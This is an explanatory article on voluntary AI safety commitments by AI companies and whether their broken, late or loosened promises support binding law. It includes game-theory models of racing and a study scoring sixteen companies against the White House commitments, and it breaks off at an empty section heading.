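# Broken and loosened voluntary AI safety commitments as evidence for binding law

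## What the companies promised and how the argument for law uses it

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make about how they will test, protect and release their models. No court or regulator can enforce them as such. Most date from 2023 or later and concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The best known are eight promises that companies made to the US government in 2023 (the White House commitments) and a longer set that sixteen companies signed for a summit in Seoul in 2024 (the Seoul commitments). The Seoul signatories agreed to write safety frameworks, documents that set out how each company will handle dangerous models.

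Companies have since broken some of these promises, met others late and rewritten several to require less. Advocates of regulation see this record as proof that competition weakens any promise nobody can enforce, and that only binding law will withstand it. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the wording of the promises, which is firm in a few places and very weak in others.

### The White House commitments

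On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust. A second round followed on 12 September, with the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The newcomers were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, which makes sixteen companies by the count of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

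The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it the companies promise to:

1. red-team their models, that is, attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, using both staff and outside experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and with each other;
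3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who holds them run it) against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar ways for people to tell that audio or images come from an AI;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, what uses suit it, and how it did in safety tests;
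7. prioritize research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders could easily prove a breach of only a few of these promises. Promise 6 is the clearest, because they can check whether a report exists. Companies usually meet it with a model card (or system card), a document they publish with a model to report how they tested it and what they found. By contrast, a company can "work toward" information sharing to almost any degree it likes. Promise 4 turned out to be nearly as open to interpretation. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta that left out jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent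 researcher who tracks the companies, told the outlet that the wording was so vague that even a programme with such gaps arguably complied.

The promises about particular models are also narrow in scope. In July 2023 they covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A company that released a model only as good as GPT-4 did not have to report on it. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every later flagship model, but if it means the day of each release, the promise applies only to the company in the lead. Wang and colleagues note that for the September round the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the signatory's own best model so far. A company accused of skipping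 a report can therefore sometimes answer that it never promised one, and whether it is right may depend on which version applies to it.

Nobody presented the commitments as a substitute for law. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The drafters did not specify whose regulations would count, so it is debatable whether a state law would end the promises or only a federal one. Three days after the announcement, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step and had to lead to binding regulation.

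Supporters of regulation can argue for binding law without showing that any company broke a promise, because the government that collected the promises already planned to replace them. Those who argue from failure make the stronger claim that the promises were tried and did not work.

From the start, there was little way to check whether the companies kept their promises. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) pointed out that the commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises or to tell the public about progress. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the commitments.

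### The Seoul commitments

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) jointly with South Korea on 21 May 2024. Ten of the sixteen original signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six, which gave the list a wider geographic reach than the White House commitments, were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, were not among the original signatories. The UK government had added more organisations by 7 February 2025.

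AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the commitments (2024). They are more demanding and more specific than the White House text. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, each company has to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless safeguards (measures that limit misuse, theft or loss of control of the model) reduced it, and explain how it chose them. It also has to describe how it will keep risk below the thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one.

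The strictest promise in either text applies if no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds. In that case, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The passage opens with "in the extreme", but it makes no exception for commercial need and does not depend on what rivals do.

The signatories promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking them. They reaffirmed the eight White House promises almost word for word, but with a wider scope, because the Seoul definition of frontier AI covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A model that only equals the most advanced one is therefore included.

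Near the top of the text, the signatories wrote that their approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, provided they explain the changes and their reasons in public. This softens much of what they promised. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so the reservation arguably covers it too, and a company that weakens that promise and publishes its reasons can claim to be complying with the text it signed.

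### What a safety framework does

A safety framework is a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic called its 2023 framework a "responsible scaling policy" (RSP), and some writers still use that term for all such documents. The core of most frameworks is a set of if-then rules.

Suppose, for example, that a company worries its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that triggers stronger safeguards. *If*, in tests, people with a little training in biology get much further toward a workable plan with the model than with a search engine, *then* the company will not release the model until it has filters that block requests for help with biological weapons and better protection of the weights against theft. This promise to delay release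 until the safeguards are ready is a pause commitment, which can also cover development.

The company itself picks the threshold, designs the test, reads the result and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The Seoul text calls for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but gives none of them a veto. Outsiders can check whether a framework exists and roughly whether it covers the items on the Seoul list, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a company has stayed below its own threshold.

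Many companies did produce the documents. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had published frameworks around the deadline and that Google DeepMind had updated an existing one. Wildeford thought that voluntary promises were a better starting point than many assume, but that stronger measures would soon be necessary.

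### The Paris Call of November 2026

The latest pledge of this kind is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted Sakana AI.

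Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. xAI is not listed among either the signatories or the non-signatories.

Signatory developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies jointly promise to work on common evaluation methods and ways to warn each other of serious incidents. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork, but it is looser than they were in that it sets no deadlines and contains no risk threshold at which a company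 must stop. Without deadlines, critics will find it harder to show in 2028 that any company fell short.

The Paris signatories rely on the law more openly than their predecessors did. They call for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. That commitment requires very little where no authority has done so.

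### The case for law in its advocates' words

The argument predates most of the events now cited for it. In autumn 2023, before the Seoul summit, an essay in OMFIF (2023), a forum for central banks and public investors, warned that responsible scaling policies already let companies set their rules aside if they feared irresponsible competitors. It said policy-makers should know that voluntary commitments were insufficient. A prediction that comes true is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the facts afterwards, but one essay's foresight about one clause does not make a tested theory.

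*AI Safety Newsletter #36*, published by the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, briefly sets out the whole argument. It describes responsible scaling policies as "voluntary and unenforceable", argues that pressure for profit can erode safety practices even at companies with the best intentions, and concludes that binding legal requirements are necessary.

Max Tegmark puts more weight on competition. He is an MIT professor and heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that whatever their intentions, companies have an incentive "to always rush out new products before the competitor does". He proposes "an FDA for AI", modelled on the US agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them. In a TechCrunch interview that circulated as Powered by AI's *The trap Anthropic built for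 itself*, he blamed the companies for never asking the government to turn their promises into a law that "binds even our most sloppy competitors". On this view, a law that restrained careless companies would also protect careful ones, by letting them keep their safeguards without falling behind competitors.

Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute, also supplies some of the evidence. Reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) fairly cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its fears. That is a reason to check the finding against the companies' documents rather than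 dismiss it, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published pledge.

Campaigners have used single cases in the same way. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed a letter from PauseAI UK, a group that wants a halt to frontier development (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) accuses Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, PauseAI later drew the wider lesson from Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop a pledge not to train models without safeguards guaranteed in advance.

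Not everyone who documents the companies' failures also calls for legislation. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, rated the companies' frameworks against the Seoul text and found that they fell short. But its director, Tyler Johnston, called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and asked the signatories to "follow through", according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The findings can support an argument for law or, equally, one for better promises and closer monitoring.

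### Three claims inside one argument

Advocates tend to treat three claims as one: that the promises failed, that competition made them fail, and that law would do better. Someone can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

A commitment can be said to have "failed" because the company did not do what it said, or because it did and nobody was safer for it. A bounty programme that excludes jailbreaks, for example, may keep a company's promise without making anyone safer. A promise's effect also depends on what the company would have done without it. A promise that changed a company's behaviour achieved more, even if only half kept, than one that described what the company was already doing. Wang and colleagues, who gave the sixteen White House signatories an average score of 53%, recommend that future signatories report what they changed because of a commitment, since outsiders mostly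 can't tell at present.

Competition is one of several possible causes of the broken and loosened commitments. The Center for AI Safety blames the profit motive, which a company without rivals would also have. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, blames the market too, but adds that companies write their own rules and then judge their own performance against them. Vague drafting could also produce the same record, as could tests that proved harder to design than anyone expected in 2023. The remedy depends on the cause. Independent auditors might fix much of the problem if it comes from companies judging themselves. If it comes from competition, a rule helps only to the extent that it binds competitors, and a national law would not bind some of those abroad.

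The argument for binding law claims that it would work better than voluntary commitments, but the companies' record is evidence only about the commitments. Even if every promise had failed, that would not show whether legislators would write a good statute, whether a regulator could detect violations, or whether the companies would succeed in lobbying to weaken it. Evidence on those questions has to come from existing laws, such as those governing other industries or the first AI statutes.

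### Why broken, late and loosened promises count differently

A promise is broken when the company does not do what it said, late when the company does it after the due date, and loosened when the company rewrites it to require less. Broken, late and loosened promises support the three claims to very different degrees, though headline writers often call them all broken.

A plainly broken promise is the best evidence that the promises failed, and it makes a decent case for law because penalties are aimed at that kind of conduct. It is weak evidence that competition caused the breach, because companies seldom announce a breach, let alone explain it, and critics have to infer the motive from insiders' accounts or the timing. How clear a breach is also depends on the promise's wording. With the White House commitments, for example, a critic must first show that the commitments covered the model.

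Lateness is sometimes minor, and a framework that appears a month after the Paris summit has probably harmed nobody. A safety report that appears weeks after a model's release is more serious, because people are already using the model and the report can no longer inform anyone's view of whether the company should have released it. Such delays fit the argument that companies are racing to release products and leaving the paperwork for later, but they fit an understaffed safety team just as well. The Seoul frameworks had a due date, but the White House text sets none for model reports, so a company can dispute that a report is late.

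Loosened promises are the most interesting of the three and the easiest to misread. Under the Seoul text, a company that rewrites its framework and gives public reasons may have broken no promise. Some rewriting is also desirable, for example if a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing. But these cases are the best available evidence on competition, because companies have a duty to give reasons and sometimes cite their rivals. Those explanations should be read with some caution, since a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has a strong motive to blame somebody else.

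The loosened promises complicate the design of a law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state can enforce such a rule against a company that ignores its framework, but enforcement is much harder against a company that weakens its framework and then follows it, unless the law also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain.

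## Theory: why competition might wear down an unenforced promise

Even if nobody is dishonest, competition can wear down a promise when each company earns more by cutting its safeguards than by keeping them. A simple game-theory model with invented numbers shows when cutting them earns more.

### A game with two companies

Two AI companies have promised to keep the same set of safeguards. They compete for a market that yields $100 million a year, which they split evenly if both keep the safeguards or both drop them. The safeguards cost each company $10 million a year in testing, delays and annoyed customers. A company that drops them while its rival keeps them can release sooner and takes $20 million of the rival's share.

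Dropping safeguards also makes accidents more likely. Suppose that each company that does so causes expected losses of $10 million to itself and another $10 million to its rival, because an accident at one AI company scares customers away from both. The yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | A 40, B 40 | A 10, B 60 |
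| A cuts safeguards | A 60, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A earns 60 by cutting its own and 40 by keeping them. If B cuts, A earns 30 by cutting and 10 by keeping. Whatever B does, A earns 20 more by cutting, and the same is true for B. So both cut and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had kept their word. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma arises only with certain numbers. A company that drops its safeguards while its rival keeps them gains 20, because it takes 20 in market share and saves 10 in costs but loses 10 to accidents it brings on itself. If those accident losses were above 30, each company would keep its safeguards out of self-interest and the promise would be unnecessary. If they were below 5, both companies would earn more without safeguards, whatever happened to the public.

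Much therefore depends on how much of the damage falls on the company that causes it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect AI companies to bear less, partly because customers can't judge how safe a model is and partly because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

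### When a promise is worth keeping

A promise changes this game only if breaking it costs the company something. A company that cares only about profit will keep its promise when:

gain from breaking it < reputational cost + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

Suppose a breach costs $8 million in lost customers, staff and goodwill. The next table starts with a promise that carries no penalty and changes one or two terms at a time. Amounts are again in millions of dollars.

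| Situation | Gain from breaking | Cost of breaking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20 | 8 | breaks |
| 10% chance of a penalty of 50 | 20 | 8 + 5 = 13 | breaks |
| 25% chance of a penalty of 50 | 20 | 8 + 12.5 = 20.5 | keeps |
| 10% chance of a penalty of 125 | 20 | 8 + 12.5 = 20.5 | keeps |
| No penalty, but a breach costs 22 in reputation | 20 | 22 | keeps |
| No penalty, and cutting wins only 5 from the rival | 5 | 8 | keeps |

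The last two rows matter for the argument about law because an unenforced promise holds in both, in one case because the public cares enough and in the other because carelessness wins few customers. In the row with a 10% chance of a penalty of 50, the company breaks its promise even with a law in place. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, which would add no more than 1 to the cost of breaking the promise even if the state caught every violation.

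The damage to a company's reputation also depends on whether anyone notices the breach. If outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the expected damage falls from 8 to 4. Nobody set up monitoring for the White House commitments, so the expected damage from breaking them was smaller than it could have been. A company probably loses less goodwill by rewriting a promise in public than by secretly breaking it and being found out, so under pressure it should usually prefer to loosen the promise.

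The effect of a law also depends on whom it covers. If a penalty forces A to keep its safeguards but leaves B free to cut them, A earns 10, less than the 30 it would earn with no law. A law that binds both raises each company's earnings from 30 to 40. A company in this position could sincerely want regulation and still refuse to act alone.

Rivals can sometimes keep a promise without a regulator because they compete repeatedly. Suppose A and B each keep their safeguards until the other cuts, after which both cut for good. If A cuts first, it earns 60 in the first year and 30 a year after that. If it keeps its word, it earns 40 every year. Keeping its word is more profitable if A gives next year's profit at least two-thirds of the weight of this year's, as an ordinary business does. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and there is a next round. Askell and colleagues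 agree that repeated games are easier to solve, but add that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round.

### How much trust can do

All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They assume that companies care only about profit, which they call a worst case and don't find plausible, and that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that the second assumption may be false, for instance because latecomers can copy the leader's research. If being early brings little advantage, companies have little reason to cut corners to get there.

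In their model, a company estimates the probability *p* that its rival will cooperate and compares the expected payoffs of its two options. With the numbers in the first table, the expected payoff is 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*) for keeping the safeguards and 60*p* + 30(1 − *p*) for cutting them. Cutting pays 20 more for every value of *p*, so even a company certain that its rival will cooperate would cut.

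Now suppose that customers avoid a careless company only when its rival is careful. A company that cuts safeguards alone then earns 35 instead of 60, and keeping them becomes the better choice if *p* is above 80%. If a company whose rival cheats also earns 20 instead of 10, then 67% is enough. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation likelier: more trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a company whose rival cheats, a smaller reward for cheating, and a worse outcome when everybody cheats.

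Regulation can influence several of these, but so can inspections run by the industry itself. The paper also acknowledges that it leaves out some complications: cooperation comes in degrees, companies may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. This last problem is serious for a promise to "work toward" something, because a rival can't respond to a breach that nobody can identify.

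### More racers, and racers who know too much

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, and is older than any of the promises. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

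Each team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team finds losing as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning, so a team's own recklessness seems to matter less to it as the number of rivals grows. Balancing the two effects gives a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

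Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. If *e* falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams drops from 60% to 20% when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, and from 67% to 45% when they know every team's capability.

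In this model, publishing what AI systems can do can make things worse, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risk. This unexpected result is awkward for the voluntary commitments, in which companies promised the White House that they would publish such information. Askell and colleagues, on the other hand, favour transparency because it builds trust. Both results can hold if they concern different information. Rivals can learn how close the race is from a report on capabilities and whether a promise still holds from a report on safeguards, though a model card usually contains both.

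The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas today's companies sell one AI system after another and several earn money at once, so its percentages aren't forecasts. It supports the claim that rivalry can erode safety, but it contains no promises and no regulator, so it can't show whether a promise would slow the erosion.

### The formal case for voluntary commitments

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model safety promises in a race and conclude in favour of them. Teams meet in pairs and race toward a large prize. Safe teams spend resources on safety at every step, while unsafe teams spend none and move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Over time, teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

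Without promises, whether teams act safely depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the chance of disaster is below 33%, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, because the extra speed outweighs the danger. Above 78%, teams choose safety without any pressure. Between those thresholds, teams face a dilemma because they would do better if all were safe but drift toward being unsafe.

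A regulator that punishes every unsafe team can fix the problem in the middle range of risk, but it also suppresses risk-taking where the risk is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance, and with a new technology it seldom does. Han and colleagues therefore let each team choose whether to pledge to be safe before a race. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team pledges and then cheats, the other team or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down, but a team that never pledged goes unpunished.

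With this option, openly unsafe teams prevail where the risk is low. Teams that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats do best in the lower part of the dilemma range. Safety also prevails at higher risks. The results are similar when an institution punishes the cheats. However, when punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive, and the authors stress that the scheme needs an effective way to sanction them.

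In this paper, "voluntary" means that a team is free to join an agreement. Once it has joined, somebody can punish it for breaking the agreement, and the paper suggests legal contracts for this purpose. The White House and Seoul commitments have no such sanction. Advocates of binding law could cite the paper as an argument for a scheme that companies may choose to join but can't break without penalty.

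The pledges are also conditional. A team willing to pledge still cuts corners if its partner refuses, so it is never the only careful one. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high has no such condition, which makes it stricter as written and, by this logic, harder to keep.

The model leans toward leniency because it counts only what the teams win and lose, so "low risk" means low enough for the teams. Anyone who expects an AI disaster to hurt bystanders would want safety to prevail at risks well below 33%.

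### Promising in order to avoid a law

Companies may also make promises to head off regulation. Askell and colleagues note that other industries have sometimes done this. Suppose a company expects a law that would cost it $30 million and puts the chance of it at 50%. The expected cost is $15 million, so a voluntary promise that costs $10 million is worth making if it prevents the law. If the political mood changes and the chance falls to 20%, the expected cost is only $6 million and the promise is no longer worth keeping.

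On this account, a promise can weaken without any change in competition, because legislators have lost interest. It also means that voluntary promises and law are not always alternatives, since a credible threat of law may be why companies keep their promises. But companies must believe that keeping their promises could avert the law. If a government intends to legislate regardless of what they do, as the White House said it did in 2023, they have less of this reason to keep them.

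### A prediction from July 2024

Hermle and Leicht reached a similar conclusion without equations in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role In Their Own Governance* (2024). They wrote that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argue that only large technology firms and big investors can afford to fund frontier models, and that these backers won't spend billions on a model the developer might refuse to release for altruistic reasons. If a company insists on caution, the backers can fund a less cautious one. In terms of the condition above, breaking a promise gains a company continued access to capital as well as customers.

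They thought the reputational cost was small, and pointed out that Meta had published no such policy and hadn't suffered for it. That example no longer holds, because Meta later published a framework, close to the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. Some pressure was evidently enough to get Meta to publish.

The people who promoted these policies didn't expect them to be enough either. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from a nonprofit that helped devise them, predicted that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by another supporter, said that voluntary adoption could not replace regulation. But doubting that promises will be enough is different from predicting that companies will drop them. Anthropic was more optimistic on that point. In *The case for targeted regulation*, it said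 it was convinced that developers could comply with such policies and stay competitive, though it also wanted enforceable rules.

Gallagher says events proved Hermle and Leicht right, citing Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment. This is a limited success for their prediction, which gave no date and no test for what counted as "inconvenient", so it would have been hard to prove wrong. Anthropic also rewrote its policy rather than abandoning it.

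Hermle and Leicht wanted legislation, but they argued against basing it on the companies' own frameworks, because legislators would then start from an outline the industry had drafted to suit itself. SB 53 is close to what they warned against, because it enforces the companies' own frameworks.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks the standard game is the wrong model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that some unnamed companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

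The remark, as stated, doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, B also takes advantage of a careful A. That game is a dilemma because both companies would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual carelessness, so both could gain from an agreement. Karnofsky's objection holds if some rivals lack that preference.

Suppose B thinks AI accidents are unlikely, and puts the losses from each careless company at 2 instead of 10. B then expects to earn 40 if both keep their safeguards and 46 if both cut them. A still prefers mutual restraint, but B would expect to lose 6 by agreeing to it. A company that is behind might also oppose mutual restraint if it expects a joint pause to preserve the leader's advantage.

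Most voluntary remedies don't solve this problem. Better monitoring and more trust help companies that want the same outcome and fear being cheated, but B wants a different outcome. A conditional pledge would protect A from being the only careful company, but B would never sign, so A would end up cutting too. Promises can still be useful when they require little sacrifice. Karnofsky defends ambitious but achievable goals, arguing that embarrassment and annoyed bosses are often enough to get a company to meet them. By the same logic, embarrassment won't hold a company to a pause that might last years.

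A law doesn't need B's consent, so the objection leaves the case for law stronger than the case for better promises. But because B now gains 28 by cutting instead of 20, stopping B takes a larger or more likely penalty, and B has a strong reason to lobby against the bill. If B is in another country, a national law may bind only A and leave A with the worst result in the table. Karnofsky accepts that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but doubts that the current political climate will produce strict rules.

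His claim that rivals would exploit a pause calls for some caution, because he works for Anthropic and the claim is convenient for a company that has just dropped its promise to pause. It is also a claim about what particular companies want, and a payoff table cannot establish that.

### From a mechanism to a particular case

The models show that competition can lead a company to break a sincere promise when cutting safeguards wins a lot of business, most of the damage falls on others, and the company loses little by breaking its word. They can't show that these conditions held when a particular company loosened a particular promise. Every number in the tables above is invented, and nobody has published the real ones. A company might also have loosened its promise because its tests didn't work or because the threat of legislation had faded.

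These explanations make different predictions, so they can be tested. If competition is the main cause, burdensome promises such as a pause should give way first, especially when rivals are close, while easy ones such as publishing a framework should survive. If bad tests are the main cause, companies should revise their promises after failed tests, whatever rivals are doing. If fading political pressure is the main cause, promises should weaken across the industry at about the same time, including at companies with a comfortable lead.

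## Studies that score companies against their promises

Testing these explanations requires a record of which promises the companies kept. Several outside groups have tried to compile one by scoring the companies, and most of the scores are low. But a company that scores 53% hasn't necessarily broken 47% of its promises, because some scores depend mainly on how much a company publishes, and others on standards it never promised to meet.

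### The White House promises in 30 indicators

The most detailed scores come from Wang and colleagues. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the wording of the official text, and applied them to all sixteen signatories. Two of the four authors separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled disagreements. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which excluded press reports and leaks, whether favorable or unfavorable.

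OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the published paper, which appeared in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. Other figures circulate because the paper's abstract has 54% and the abstract by Wang and colleagues on the conference website has 52%.

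Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Apple. The paper's results section gives a different average, 22.9%, because of how Palantir is scored. In the item-by-item tables of their longer version, Wang and colleagues pass Palantir on all three weight-protection indicators because, to their knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. The 17% average counts Palantir as a failure. Leaving it out would give 18%, so the finding holds either way.

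### How silence becomes a zero

One of the three weight-protection indicators is "Insider threat detection program", a system for noticing when someone inside the company tries to steal or leak the weights. In the White House text, companies promise a robust program, on a par with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues searched each company's documents for evidence of one. Anthropic scored 1 because its responsible scaling policy mentions an insider risk program. Google scored 0 because they found "no clear indication" of such a program for its Gemini models.

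Google may well have a program to protect its models, since it is a large company with many trade secrets, but the White House text doesn't require it to describe its security in public. It would score 0 whether it had an excellent program it kept quiet about or no program at all. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sell related security services, but all three scored 0 because none had clearly stated that it used those services to protect its own models.

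Each indicator is worth 3.3 points of a company's total, so a company that doesn't disclose information on a few of them can fall far down the ranking. Salesforce reported 19 of its own red-teaming exercises but failed the indicator for internal red-teaming because it hadn't shown that they covered the kinds of risk the commitment lists.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without leaving any public evidence. They defend their method by arguing that the companies made their promises in public and say they favour transparency. They also note that at least one company met each of the weight-protection indicators, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves. This is a good argument for companies to publish more, but a missing document doesn't show that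 a company broke its promise.

Some of the errors favour the companies. Companies whose flagship models don't produce sound or images automatically pass all four watermarking indicators, which is largely why watermarking has the highest average score of any commitment, 92.2%. IBM passed 16 of the 30 indicators (53%), but four of those were automatic watermarking passes. Of the 26 indicators that applied to it, IBM passed 12 (46%). The scorers also gave companies credit for good conduct even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the scorers note that encrypted messaging on its platforms hides the sexual exploitation of children from detection.

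Public reporting is the fairest place to look for broken promises, because a company that publishes nothing has failed to do what it said. The average score was 64%. All sixteen companies reported what their flagship models could do, which also helps them advertise the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) passed the indicator for reporting safety evaluations. That result depends on a strict reading, because Cohere, IBM and Nvidia had published some safety results but failed for leaving out severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons. The official text asks for dangerous-capability results only where publishing them is responsible. Another problem is that Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was powerful enough for the reporting promise to cover it.

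The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the scores clearly weren't random, but the scorers read the same evidence differently in the other 117 cases. Wang and colleagues blame much of this disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. If two researchers with a written rubric can't agree on whether a company has "empowered" its trust and safety team, the company and the public probably won't agree either.

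### Early and late signatories

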